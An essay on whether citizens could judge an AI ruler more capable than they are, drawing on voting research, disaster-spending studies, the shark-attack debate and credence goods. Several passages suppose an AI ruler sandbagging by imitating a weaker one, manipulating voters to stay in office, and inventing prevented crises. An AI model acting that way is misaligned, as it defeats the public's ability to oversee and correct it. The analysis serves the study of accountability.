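# Whether citizens can judge the performance of an AI ruler more capable than they are

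## What must citizens know to judge a ruler by results?

Retrospective accountability means keeping or removing a ruler based on its past performance. Democratic citizens control their governments largely in this way. They leave officials much freedom between elections, then look at how things have gone and vote. Audit offices and parliamentary committees also review performance, but more closely. All of this assumes that the people judging can tell a good record from a bad one.

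The assumption is weakest where the ruler knows far more than the people judging it, and an AI ruler could be the extreme case. An AI ruler is an AI system that makes binding government decisions, such as setting tax rates, over a broad range of policy, rather than advising the people who make them. The capability gap is how far such a system exceeds the people judging it in understanding, predicting and acting on the matters it governs. The gap can vary between matters, so a system might forecast tax revenue better than any treasury and still know less than villagers do about what they want from their school. Judging the ruler is hardest when the gap is wide across most of what governments do, which is also when handing over power would look most attractive.

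No state has an AI ruler. The closest example in the news is Diella, a virtual assistant on Albania's public-services website. Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister in September 2025 and made it responsible for public procurement. Fortune (2025) reported that parliament passed the new cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes. A year later, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In November 2026, the Constitutional Court released its reasons for rejecting an opposition challenge. The judges treated Diella as a platform without legal personality, found that the decrees did not make it a cabinet member, and held that officials remain accountable for whatever they do through it, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026).

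Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here the citizens are the principal and the ruler is the agent. The essay *Blame the Principals* disputes the standard complaint that voters lack the tools to keep politicians in line. It blames the voters themselves, arguing that they are irrational about which policies they favour and about how they discipline politicians to deliver them. That may be right about human politics, but the worry about an AI ruler doesn't depend on it, because perfectly sensible citizens could still have no idea what their ruler might have done for them and didn't.

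### Sanctioning and selection

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012) calls A accountable to B when there is an understanding that A should act on B's behalf and B has the power to reward or punish A for how A does it. Elections give citizens a blunt form of that power, and political scientists disagree about what citizens use it for.

On one account, voting is a means of sanctioning, which deters bad conduct by the threat of removal. Hart and Matthews, in *Quality Control*, a book of experiments on how people judge incumbents, trace this view to the political scientist V. O. Key, writing in 1966. John Ferejohn gave a stark version of it twenty years later. According to Wikisum's *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, an anonymous set of study notes, he argues that voters can't trust anybody's campaign promises, so challengers are interchangeable.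 Voters therefore gain nothing by replacing the incumbent, but the threat of removal gives the incumbent a reason to produce good results. The threat works only if voters judge the incumbent by how the country as a whole has done. If each voter considers only their own finances, the incumbent can play them off against one another and win support while giving them little in return.

On the other account, voters use elections to select better types of ruler. Past results then matter as evidence, because a government that ran the economy well is probably competent, and a competent government will probably do well again. Hart and Matthews associate this view with Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson's work on economic voting. Morris Fiorina's 1981 book on American elections falls somewhere between the two accounts. His voters keep a running tally of how each party has performed, and the tally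 shapes what they expect from it next. They don't need to follow policy in detail, since they can see and feel the results. Much of the appeal of retrospective voting is that voters need to know so little, and this also makes it tempting to suppose that the same method would work on a ruler of any ability.

Sanctioning and selection can conflict. Voters who look ahead will choose whoever they expect to govern best from now on, so they won't carry out a threat to remove an incumbent who has slacked but is still the best candidate. If rulers differ precisely in whether they are tempted to slack, then evidence of slacking is evidence of a bad type, and removing the slacker both punishes and selects. Elections can therefore do both jobs in some cases, though some readers have taken Fearon's chapter to show that they cannot. But if rulers differ mainly in ability, the conflict is real, and it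 gets worse as the gap in ability between the incumbent and any replacement grows.

Sanctioning also requires that the ruler mind losing office, which can usually be assumed of human politicians. Whether an AI ruler minded would depend on how its developers had trained it. An AI indifferent to removal would not be tempted to misbehave to stay in office, but the threat of removal would not improve its conduct either, so citizens would have to rely on selection alone.

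### From a result to a verdict

Hart and Matthews divide the retrospective voter's work into integration, which is forming an overall impression of how things are going from a stream of information, and appraisal, which is deciding whether that impression is good or bad. When the ruler is more capable than its judges, it helps to divide the work further, into five steps: observe the outcome, attribute it to the ruler, compare it with what was achievable, apply a standard of value, and act on the verdict.

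In an invented case, a ruler cuts the tax on wages and raises the tax on consumption to make up the revenue. Two years later, employment has risen by 2%, from 10 million people to 10.2 million.

Somebody first has to observe this. A household survey and a count of payroll records may give different totals, and a person with two hours of work a week may or may not count as employed. The figures also arrive month by month, so a citizen has to decide what to make of a rise of 3% in the first year and a fall in the second. Still, people have some footing here, because they know whether they and their neighbours have jobs. (They have much less footing with outcomes that are rare or slow, such as the risk of a pandemic or the state of the pension fund in forty years.)

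Attribution is harder, because employment can rise by 200,000 after the reform without the reform having caused the rise. If an export boom would have raised employment by 1.5% anyway, the reform accounts for only 50,000 of the jobs. If a slump abroad would have cut employment by 1%, the reform accounts for 300,000 jobs and was more successful than the headline figure suggests. Hart and Matthews call the effect of such outside forces spillover, and they think globalisation has made it worse. Researchers disagree about whether real voters correct for it, with a large body of evidence on each side.

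Suppose citizens also find out that employment would have stayed flat without the reform, so the whole 2% rise is the ruler's doing. They still don't know whether 2% is good. To judge that, they need a separate estimate of what would have happened if the ruler had chosen the best option open to it. Perhaps another design of the same reform would have raised employment by 6%, in which case the ruler delivered a third of what it could have.

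Hart and Matthews illustrate the same difficulty with a Canadian who has respiratory symptoms and has to wait a week to see the family doctor. The patient knows exactly how long the wait was but can't tell from it whether the public health system is performing well or poorly. In practice, people compare the wait with what it was under the last government or what it is in a neighbouring country. These comparisons work reasonably well for human governments, since the last government had roughly the same abilities as this one. For an AI ruler, they show whether it does better than people did, but not how well it did relative to what it was able to do.

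Knowing all the facts about a policy's results doesn't settle how good those results are. Pensioners in this example pay more for their shopping and have no wages on which to save tax. The new jobs may be badly paid, or most of them may be in the capital. Citizens will disagree about how to weigh these effects. A ruler that understands economics better than they do can predict more accurately what a policy will do to pensioners, but it isn't obvious that this gives it any special authority on how much the pensioners' loss should count.

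Citizens then have to act, and what they should do depends on the purpose of the vote. Someone who votes to sanction the ruler needs a threshold, say 1.5%, and has to stick to it. Someone who votes to select a ruler needs an opinion about the replacement, because a ruler that fell well short of its best may still be better than its successor. Both need enough fellow citizens to vote the same way, and a means of removal that works even if the ruler wants to stay.

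So a wide capability gap harms some steps in judging a ruler more than others. Citizens could still observe many outcomes and value them much as they do now, at least while the ruler doesn't interfere with statistics or public debate. They would find it harder to tell which outcomes the ruler caused if its policies worked through mechanisms that no human economist understood. The gap most impairs their ability to compare results with what was achievable, because that depends on the ruler's capabilities, which they are badly placed to know.

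### Competence and good faith

A ruler's record depends on both its competence (what it can achieve) and its good faith (whether it uses that ability for the citizens' ends). Citizens care about both, but they cannot tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

The tax reform shows why. Write *c* for the largest rise in employment that the ruler could have brought about, and *g* for the share of it that the ruler actually pursued. The rise that citizens see is then

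*y* = *g* × *c*

and with *y* = 2% they have one equation and two unknowns. A ruler that could have managed 6% and went after a third of it fits the record. So does a ruler that could have managed 2% at most and went after all of it. This is a crude way to put it, because a ruler in bad faith needn't be idle. It might have written the tax code with great skill to favour industries that it wanted to see grow for purposes of its own, with the 2% as a by-product. But the crude version is enough to make the trouble visible, and it leaves out luck, which makes matters worse.

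The difference matters because the two rulers call for different responses. Citizens should thank the honest but limited ruler and perhaps look for a more capable one. Threatening it is pointless because it is already doing its best. If the ruler is able but holding back, they should change its incentives, restrict it or remove it. If they mistake it for the honest one, they will reward it for giving them a third of what they could have had, and they will have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

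A longer record helps citizens tell a limited ruler from an able one that is holding back only if the two come to behave differently. Ten terms of 2% are as consistent with either ruler as one term is. Bad conditions should lower the limited ruler's results, while the able one can draw on its reserve. But an able ruler that understood how citizens judge it could let its own results fall by the same amount. Formal models of elections usually deal with the opposite pretence, in which a below-average politician who badly wants to stay in office imitates an able one. Voters do fairly well out of that, because they get something like good policy for as long as the imitation lasts. When an able ruler imitates a weak one, citizens get less than they could have. How much less, and for how long, depends on what they can observe and whom they could put in the ruler's place.

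### Delegation to more capable people

This applies to some extent to every government whose members know more than the voters, and it would be no reason for alarm if it applied equally to all of them. Landa and Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that the purpose of representative government is to delegate to more competent people. (Epistocracy is rule by those with special competence.) They define representative democracy as a system in which the governed choose those who govern in reasonably fair competitive elections, and the winners then have significant leeway to rule as they like until the next one. They consider this a relationship of ruling, though democrats may prefer to call it something else, and they think it is defensible because elections improve the rulers. The prospect of re-election changes how officeholders behave and which abilities they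 develop, which they call treatment. Repeated elections also bring forward people who suit the job. Landa and Pevnick are describing what well-designed institutions could do, and they concede that many existing ones fall short.

Their argument also has to answer an old objection to epistocracy, that reasonable people disagree about who is competent. We can test airline pilots because we agree on what a good pilot does, but we have no comparable test for rulers. Elections are supposed to solve this problem by letting citizens decide for themselves, repeatedly, based on results. If citizens can't judge the results, elections don't answer the objection.

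Citizens can mostly judge a human ruler's results, or at least they have help. Many people know about as much as a finance minister does, including the opposition's finance spokesman, former ministers, treasury officials, academic economists and the minister's counterparts abroad. If the spokesman says that the reform should have raised employment by 4%, she can show her calculations and other economists can check them. Most voters will never look at the arithmetic, but they rely on somebody competent and hostile having done so. These peers also roughly limit how much ability a minister could hide. Finance ministers differ in ability, but not so widely that one of them could be three times as good as she seems for a whole career without a colleague noticing.

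Some uses of AI in government would leave this kind of check in place. Rama has promised that anyone with concerns about Albania's new procurement system will be able to follow the process and check it by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That promise is reasonable for a tender, because a losing bidder can go through the file and see whether the lowest qualified offer won.

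A national tax reform by a far more capable ruler is harder to judge. A critic can't list the options the ruler considered and rejected, and may not recognise the best of them even if it were described to her. She can say that 2% seems low, but she can't show that 6% was possible. There is also no former ruler of similar ability, with a motive to criticise, who could show it for her. Another AI system of comparable ability might be able to, but citizens would then need a way to judge that system too.

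## How well do voters judge human governments?

Voters judging a human government have help from critics as able as its ministers, so their task is probably about as easy as judging a ruler gets. If they still judge badly, some of the difficulty of judging an AI ruler comes from something other than its greater capability.

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how well voters judge governments, partly because they have mostly studied the economy, which has so many causes that it's hard to say what a sensible voter should conclude from it. Voters' responses to natural disasters are easier to interpret, because no president causes a hurricane and the federal government records what it spends in each county before and after one.

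### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records for some 3,100 American counties on presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, property and crop damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending. They divided the spending into relief, which is paid out after a disaster (for example, to compensate farmers for lost crops), and preparedness, which includes flood barriers, firefighter training and earthquake contingency plans. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the election. They compared each county with its own record in other years and adjusted for nationwide changes in each year, so a permanently Republican county or a national recession couldn't produce the result.

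Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party an estimated 0.77 percentage points there, which works out to about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a reward at most about a seventh as large as the one for relief.

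The relief result is a bit less secure than it looks, because presidents send more relief to counties that already support them. Each extra percentage point of vote share at the previous election was associated with 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote, but a county that was drifting towards the president's party for some other reason, and got more relief because of it, would still look as if it had rewarded the party for the relief.

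Ignoring preparedness would be a reasonable way to vote if preparedness didn't work, so they also estimated its effect. Preparedness spending that was 1% higher over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving is about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle. Flood barriers last longer than that, so they also produce later savings. With interest at 4% a year and protection wearing out at 6% a year, each cycle's savings are worth roughly two-thirds of the previous cycle's, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar spent.

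The $15 estimate is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range of very roughly $1.60 to $13 per cycle. It is also an average over the projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project it would fund is probably worth less. Still, even the bottom of that range comes to more than $3 per dollar over the life of the investment, and voters did not reward the government for the spending.

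The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Preparedness made up 3% of disaster spending from 1985 to 2010, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a Washington University in St. Louis news article about research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending one more dollar per person on preparedness before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off. Relief spending would still have been more than ten times as large.

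Voters gave presidents an incentive, and presidents seem to have noticed it. Sanctioning can work well as a mechanism and still produce bad policy if voters reward the wrong thing.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

Healy and Malhotra consider several explanations and find evidence against most of the ones they could test. Voters might lose track of which president paid for a project that takes many years, but they also ignored projects that began and finished within a single term. They might have short memories, but relief in the year before the election earned about as much as relief over the whole three years. They might notice only big projects, but big projects earned nothing either. (The data included no measure of media coverage, so attention could still matter in some other way.)

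Voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness partly because they like direct payments. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris won the president's party no votes. Only about 0.4% of preparedness spending is paid to individuals, so nobody can tell from these data whether voters would reward preparedness spending in that form.

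That leaves the counterfactual outcome, or what would have happened under a different policy. Voters can credit a flood barrier only if they have some idea how bad the flood would have been without it. Healy and Malhotra propose this explanation without testing it, but simple arithmetic suggests it matters a great deal.

In a hypothetical river town, the chance of a flood each year is 1%, and a good levee would cut it to 0.1%. The town has a 96.1% chance of staying dry through a four-year term with a useless levee and a 99.6% chance with a good one. A voter who starts out 50% confident that the ruler built a good levee, and then sees four dry years, should become about 51% confident. She would need around thirty consecutive dry terms, or 120 years, to reach 75%. The outcome contains almost no information about the policy, so she isn't being myopic or irrational. Even this slow learning assumes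 that she knows the two flood probabilities.

Most failures of judgement come after citizens have noticed a result, when they try to work out what caused it or compare it with what was possible. But when a government prevents a flood, citizens have no result to judge, because there are no victims or photographs and the year looks like any other.

Voters can come to support prevention when something makes the danger vivid. Experts were calling flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from most of the spending. The effect may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls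 among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, so these figures exaggerate the drop, but it was probably large.

Governments could also advertise prevention. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in those counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. Bechtel's research also gives some reason for optimism, because WashU reports that people oppose preparedness spending mainly because they don't know about its advantages or misunderstand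 them, rather than because they have never lived through a disaster.

If that's right, telling people how prevention benefits them would help. This is feasible for levees, because engineers who don't work for the president can estimate flood risks and inspect the construction. Without independent experts, publicity is a poor remedy, because a ruler can advertise protection it never provided.

### Recent results, luck and rhetoric

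When voters in a real election seem to judge a government badly, they may know something that the researcher doesn't, or care about something that isn't in the data. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz tried to rule out these explanations in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012), which reports three experiments built as simple games. Participants received payments under an incumbent and then chose whether to keep or replace it. They earned more if they chose well, and the experimenters told them to give equal weight to all of the incumbent's performance.

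Participants still made mistakes. In one experiment, they gave too much weight to the incumbent's recent performance when they learned of the election close to the time of voting. In another, the result of a lottery unrelated to the incumbent affected whether they kept the incumbent. In the third, rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance led them to weigh it more heavily than the overall record. They made these mistakes even though they had money at stake and the task was close to taking an average. They didn't have to understand economics, imagine a different policy or work out who was responsible for what.

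Recency bias, the tendency to give recent results too much weight, matters because a ruler can exploit it. Suppose one government raises incomes by 2% in each of four years, while another doesn't raise them at all for three years and then raises them by 4% in the last. The first has raised incomes about twice as much overall, but a voter who looks only at the final year will prefer the second. A government that knows this has a reason to save its good news for the end of its term.

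The strength of the bias outside the laboratory seems to depend on the subject. Voters gave similar rewards for one year and three years of disaster relief, which suggests little bias in that case. This may be because people remember a cheque after a flood more easily than a growth rate.

If people let luck in a lottery affect their judgment in a game, they might also vote out a government because of a drought. Political scientists have debated this for more than twenty years, and much of the debate has been about whether shark attacks affect how people vote.

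### Did shark attacks cost Woodrow Wilson votes?

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in or near the waters of Monmouth and Ocean counties in New Jersey. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels claimed in a 2002 paper, and again in their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, that voters on the shore punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks when he ran for re-election that November. *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (Achen and Bartels 2018) restates and defends the claim.

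Achen and Bartels argue that shark attacks in New Jersey in the summer of 1916 reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote there that November. The attacks emptied the beach resorts, leaving about 75% of rooms vacant in the middle of the high season. Most scientists had believed that sharks didn't attack people unprovoked, so the story was shocking and spread nationally. People blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. In the four counties that lived off beach tourism, his share of the vote was about 3 percentage points lower than his 1912 result and the pattern in the rest of the state would predict. Within Ocean County, beach towns and towns a few miles inland voted alike in 1912 but quite differently in 1916. Achen and Bartels call this blind retrospection, meaning that voters punish the incumbent for bad times whether or not the incumbent had anything to do with them.

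Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, re-examined the evidence and found little support for an effect. They collected every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and matched the 97 from 1872 to 2012 to county results in presidential elections. On average, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. They tried ten versions of the test, including versions limited to election years and to presidents seeking re-election. Six of the estimates were negative, four were positive, and none was larger than one percentage point.

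Fowler and Hall then reanalysed New Jersey itself. Achen and Bartels had made choices such as leaving out Essex County and treating four counties with many immigrants as a separate group because of their "machines", party organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes. Fowler and Hall ran every combination of the alternatives they considered defensible: three ways to define the affected counties, two ways to allow for the previous election, three ways to treat the machines, and 22 ways to drop one county or none. In 91% of these 396 analyses the estimated loss was smaller than the original estimate, and in 74% it was not statistically significant.

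The result for the towns weakened more. Achen and Bartels had left out the beach town of Sea Side Park because they believed it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall checked the boundary records and concluded that it hadn't. Including it cut the gap between beach and inland towns from 12.8 points to 5.6, and the result was no longer statistically significant. When they extended the comparison to all four shore counties, the gap disappeared.

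In their last test, they used roughly Achen and Bartels's method to compare coastal and inland counties in 593 cases where a state held a presidential election with no recent fatal shark attack. A reliable method would have found a statistically significant difference about 5% of the time. This one found a significant difference 27% of the time, and in 32% of cases the difference was at least as large as the one in New Jersey. Votes in coastal counties often shift together for reasons unrelated to sharks, so a gap of 3 points isn't much of a surprise.

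Achen and Bartels answer all four points. They say they never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. Most attacks, they say, cause little economic loss and lead nobody to blame the president. They defend their treatment of New Jersey on historical grounds. Essex County's 1912 result, for example, is a bad baseline because the county's Democratic boss was a bitter enemy of Wilson's that year. They also object to counting Hudson County, with its docks and warehouses, as a victim of lost beach tourism. When they varied their own analysis in ways they thought fitted the politics of the time, the estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points. They argue that Fowler and Hall wrongly assumed modern electoral procedures for Sea Side Park, and that the effect reappears once the data are corrected.

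Achen and Bartels are less convincing on the 593 comparisons. They reply that coastal and inland counties obviously differ politically, and that finding other influences on elections doesn't show that sharks had none. Both points are true, but the comparisons measure how often a gap of this size appears without any sharks. If it appears often, the 1916 gap is weak evidence that sharks had an effect. The New Jersey estimate survives different control variables, but that adds little, because four neighbouring counties that share an economy and a shoreline are closer to one observation than to four. The 593 comparisons are cruder than Achen and Bartels' own. They include every kind of coast and don't account for political machines, so 32% may be too high. Even half that figure would be far above the 1% or less that the original analysis implied.

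The shark effect may be real, but one summer in one state can't establish it. The evidence on how much irrelevant events matter in general is mixed. Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and report that voters seem to punish incumbents for them most of the time. They reasonably object that Fowler and Hall don't engage with this. Healy and Malhotra, however, found no clear effect of disaster damage on the president's vote, though their estimate roughly doubled when they counted only the final year. Fowler and Hall also point to a well-known finding that college football results influence elections, which later work judged most likely a fluke.

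Even if shark attacks do reduce a president's vote, voters might not be making a mistake. Fowler and Hall mention a defence of voters by Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg, who argue that a disaster can reveal how well a government prepares for and responds to the unexpected. A voter might know that the president didn't cause the attacks and still think less of him for how he dealt with them.

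Whether voters blame a government seems to depend on somebody accusing it. Achen and Bartels looked for electoral effects of locust plagues and of the 1918 influenza pandemic and found none. Fowler and Hall object that Achen and Bartels criticise voters both for reacting to shark attacks and for not reacting to influenza, so any result would count against voters. Achen and Bartels reply that suffering rarely affects an election unless politicians or organised groups turn it into a political complaint, which nobody did in those two cases. If they're right, voters can punish a government for things outside its control when someone tells them to, and fail to punish it for things it could have handled better when nobody does.

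### How voters make up for what they don't know

Later experiments were more favorable to voters. Hart and Matthews argue that earlier experiments did not let participants complete integration and appraisal, the two tasks of a retrospective voter. Their own eleven experiments let participants complete both. They found clear recency bias, as Huber, Hill and Lenz had, but little support for blind retrospection. Participants reached judgments quickly and made reasonable use of cues. They also regularly judged performance against a benchmark, even when outside influences had made the information less clear.

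Benchmarking a country's economy against its neighbours' lets voters correct for luck without understanding how the economy works. If unemployment rises by two points both at home and in every neighbouring country, the government probably isn't the main cause, but it is more likely to be responsible if the rise happens only at home. Outside an experiment, however, someone has to supply the comparison, and incumbents tend to choose flattering ones.

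Benchmarks won't help a voter who is judging the wrong official. In *Systematically Biased Beliefs about Political Influence* (2013), Bryan Caplan and co-authors asked the general public and political experts how much different parts of government influence different outcomes. The public's answers differed greatly and systematically from the experts'. Experts can be wrong too, but punishing a governor for interest rates that the central bank sets won't improve anybody's conduct. Voters don't always make this mistake. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters credited state governors for federal disaster spending.

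### Which errors would grow with the ruler's capability?

An AI ruler might reduce this last problem. If one system sets taxes, runs the schools and builds the levees, citizens don't need to know which of a dozen offices is responsible for each.

Citizens under an AI ruler would still need to separate the effects of its decisions from luck, and that would be harder than it is with a human government. Everyone can see that no president controls sharks, but it is much less clear what a far more capable ruler could have foreseen or prevented. Some droughts would still be bad luck, but a ruler that could see the resulting food shortage coming two years ahead might have been able to avoid it. It would more often be fair to blame the ruler for failing to prevent harm, but citizens would have less idea when it was fair. Voters' errors about irrelevant events would therefore not carry over unchanged,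 because which events are irrelevant depends on what the ruler can do.

Recency bias and the preference for direct payments, by contrast, are voters' own weaknesses and would exist under any ruler. They also have fairly inexpensive partial remedies. For example, an election authority could print averages for the whole term on the ballot paper. This would work as well for an AI ruler as for a human one, provided that the authority was independent and the figures were accurate. But a more capable ruler would be better able to exploit these weaknesses. American presidents gained one extra vote for about $27,000 of relief, with only fairly crude knowledge of who would respond to it. A ruler that could predict each household's response would get votes for less, if it wanted them. It could also exploit voters' susceptibility to rhetoric, since it could be far more persuasive than any politician.

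Voters' failure to credit prevention would probably grow the most under a more capable ruler. Such a ruler can find dangers that nobody else had noticed and deal with them early, so more of its good work would consist of preventing harm. Citizens might remove a ruler that had protected them very well because its visible record looked ordinary, or keep one that had neglected prevention entirely, as long as no disaster struck. If the ruler wanted to stay in office, it would have the same reason as a president to spend money on relief instead of prevention.

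Outsiders can at least estimate the two probabilities a voter needs to judge the levee. They can use river records to estimate the risk without it, and an inspection to estimate roughly how much protection it offers. Suppose instead that the ruler says it prevented a banking collapse that would have happened through a mechanism no economist has ever described. Both probabilities, the risk before it acted and the risk after, come from the ruler. Even an honest ruler would have no easy way to prove such a claim, so a dishonest one could claim a new rescue every year.

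## Can laypeople judge experts?

People often judge experts without understanding the work. They change dentists, recommend plumbers and complain about their children's teachers. If they do this well, citizens might judge an AI ruler the same way, and its greater ability would matter less.

### The doctor and the dinner guest

Plato doubted that laypeople could judge experts. In his dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Whoever tests the doctor's answers seems to need medical knowledge himself, and a person with that knowledge would have little need for the doctor. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how novices can choose between specialists, Goldman (2001) credits Plato with stating the problem directly.

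In *Politics*, Aristotle sets out, and then answers, the argument that ordinary citizens should neither elect officials nor hold them to account. If only a physician can judge whether another physician has healed someone properly, the argument goes, then physicians should answer to physicians, and other people to their own peers. The same applies to choosing experts, since people who know geometry will choose a geometer rightly and people who can steer will choose a pilot rightly.

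Aristotle has two main answers. One is that a crowd can judge better than its members, because each of them understands a different part of the matter. If 10,001 citizens each have a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, the majority does no better than a coin toss, and at 49% it will be wrong about 98% of the time. So pooling judgments amplifies the knowledge citizens have, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Citizens could judge an AI ruler's bus timetable this way, since people in each village know whether the bus comes. But perhaps no citizen understands even a part of whether the ruler chose the best way to regulate banks.

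His other answer is that the maker isn't always the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This argument doesn't depend on having many judges, since one guest can tell that the soup is too salty.

Dewey (1927) argues in *The Public and Its Problems* that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. The journalist Walter Lippmann had recently argued that policy issues were too remote from ordinary life for the public to have informed opinions about them. Dewey thought the public's main problem was forming a community, more than a lack of information. But his shoe example gives citizens the authority to say what is wrong and leaves the remedy to someone else, which is less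 than most democrats want.

Aristotle's second answer works when users experience the result soon enough to connect it with the maker, and can tell how good the thing is by using it. A homeowner knows whether the roof leaks, but not whether the foundations would survive an earthquake, and he doesn't notice when a well-built chimney prevents a fire. A dinner guest can judge the flavour of a stew, but not whether a better cook could have made it taste better with the same ingredients, or whether the pot is slowly poisoning him. The argument therefore doesn't cover harms that are hidden, delayed or avoided.

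Plato says in the *Theaetetus* that while a feast is being prepared, a guest who can't cook has a less weighty opinion of it than the cook. He and Aristotle can both be right, because the cook is better at predicting the meal and the guest is better at judging it once he has eaten. Retrospective accountability relies on citizens being able to judge a ruler's results after living with them, as the guest judges the meal after eating it.

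### Services that nobody can judge afterwards

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can find out how good they are. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, as an example of a search good, and wine, which they have to drink first, as an example of an experience good. Aristotle's feast is an experience good too. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer can't assess even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such goods in 1973. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define them as goods for which an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs.

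A customer's satisfaction with a repair is decent evidence against undertreatment but no evidence against overtreatment. Suppose a car makes a grinding noise that an $80 brake pad would cure, but the mechanic says the whole brake system needs replacing and charges $900. The noise stops, and the driver is as pleased as she would have been with the $80 job. If he had done too little, the noise would have come back. She also can't tell from the result whether he billed her for parts he never fitted. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer may be able to rule out an unnecessary repair by inspecting the defect in the old part, but she has to be able to recognise a defective part.

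Some government services, such as refuse collection, road repair and passport renewal, are experience goods. Bank supervision, drug approval, defence and pandemic preparation are mostly credence goods. Schools and hospitals are a mixture. Parents know whether the teacher turns up and whether their child is miserable, but they have little idea whether another way of teaching fractions would have left the child better off at thirty.

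A service can also change category. Nobody can taste lead in tap water, but any competent laboratory can measure it, so citizens who trust the laboratory can judge the water supply. A wide capability gap would make services harder to judge, because citizens could no longer rely on outside experts, who can now at least partly check bank supervision. A dishonest ruler could then claim to have prevented disasters that were never going to happen, which would be overtreatment on a large scale.

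One remedy is to prevent the person who diagnoses a problem from profiting from its treatment. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) models a market in which payment can depend only on the consumer's report of how the treatment went. If a cheap treatment fails, the consumer has to wait for the expensive one. When waiting does the consumer no harm, the right contract always produces the best possible outcome. As delay becomes more harmful, it does so in fewer cases. But if the consumer can hire one agent to diagnose and another to treat, the best outcome can always be achieved, even when delay is harmful.

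Citizens could copy this by having one AI system assess whether a banking crisis is coming and another decide what to do about it. They would have to make sure the two systems didn't coordinate. The model also depends on consumers noticing when a treatment fails, and citizens can't report on a crisis that never arrived. So the separation would help most with problems people already feel.

### Satisfied students and satisfied patients

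Researchers can check lay ratings against results if they can measure quality without relying on the raters. Teaching is a good test case, except that students normally choose their own teachers. If the most motivated students pick the best-liked professors, those professors will look better than they are.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared the ratings students gave their introductory calculus professors with the students' results in calculus and in later required courses that built on it, such as statistics and aeronautics. They used records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to professors at random in both calculus and the later courses. All the calculus professors used the same syllabus and exam, and each marked one question for all the students, so a lenient professor couldn't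 do much for his own class.

Carrell and West report that professors with higher student ratings had students who did better in calculus but worse in the later courses. Both patterns held for all six rating questions, including the one that asked how much the students had learned. Three of the six negative results for later courses were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other three only at the 10% level. When Carrell and West ranked the professors, student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for student ratings.

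Carrell and West can only speculate about why. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it while others covered the subject more broadly. Students of more experienced professors did worse in calculus and better afterwards, which fits that explanation. But students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder later to raise their grades, in which case their professors deserve less credit for the improvement.

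The effects are small. A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, whether in calculus or in later courses. In calculus, this is about 0.6% of the final marks. It is also uncertain whether professors who are better at raising calculus results tend to be worse at raising later ones. Professors' rankings on the two measures have a correlation of −0.68, but the variances estimated in the underlying model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error that includes zero. An earlier working paper by Carrell and West covered other subjects too and concluded more mildly that student evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement.

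The milder conclusion is probably safer, and it still counts against student ratings. The ratings did track teaching quality, but mostly the part that students felt at the time. Students had a fair idea of how well a professor was preparing them for their upcoming exam, but little idea, or a mistaken one, of what would be useful to them a year later.

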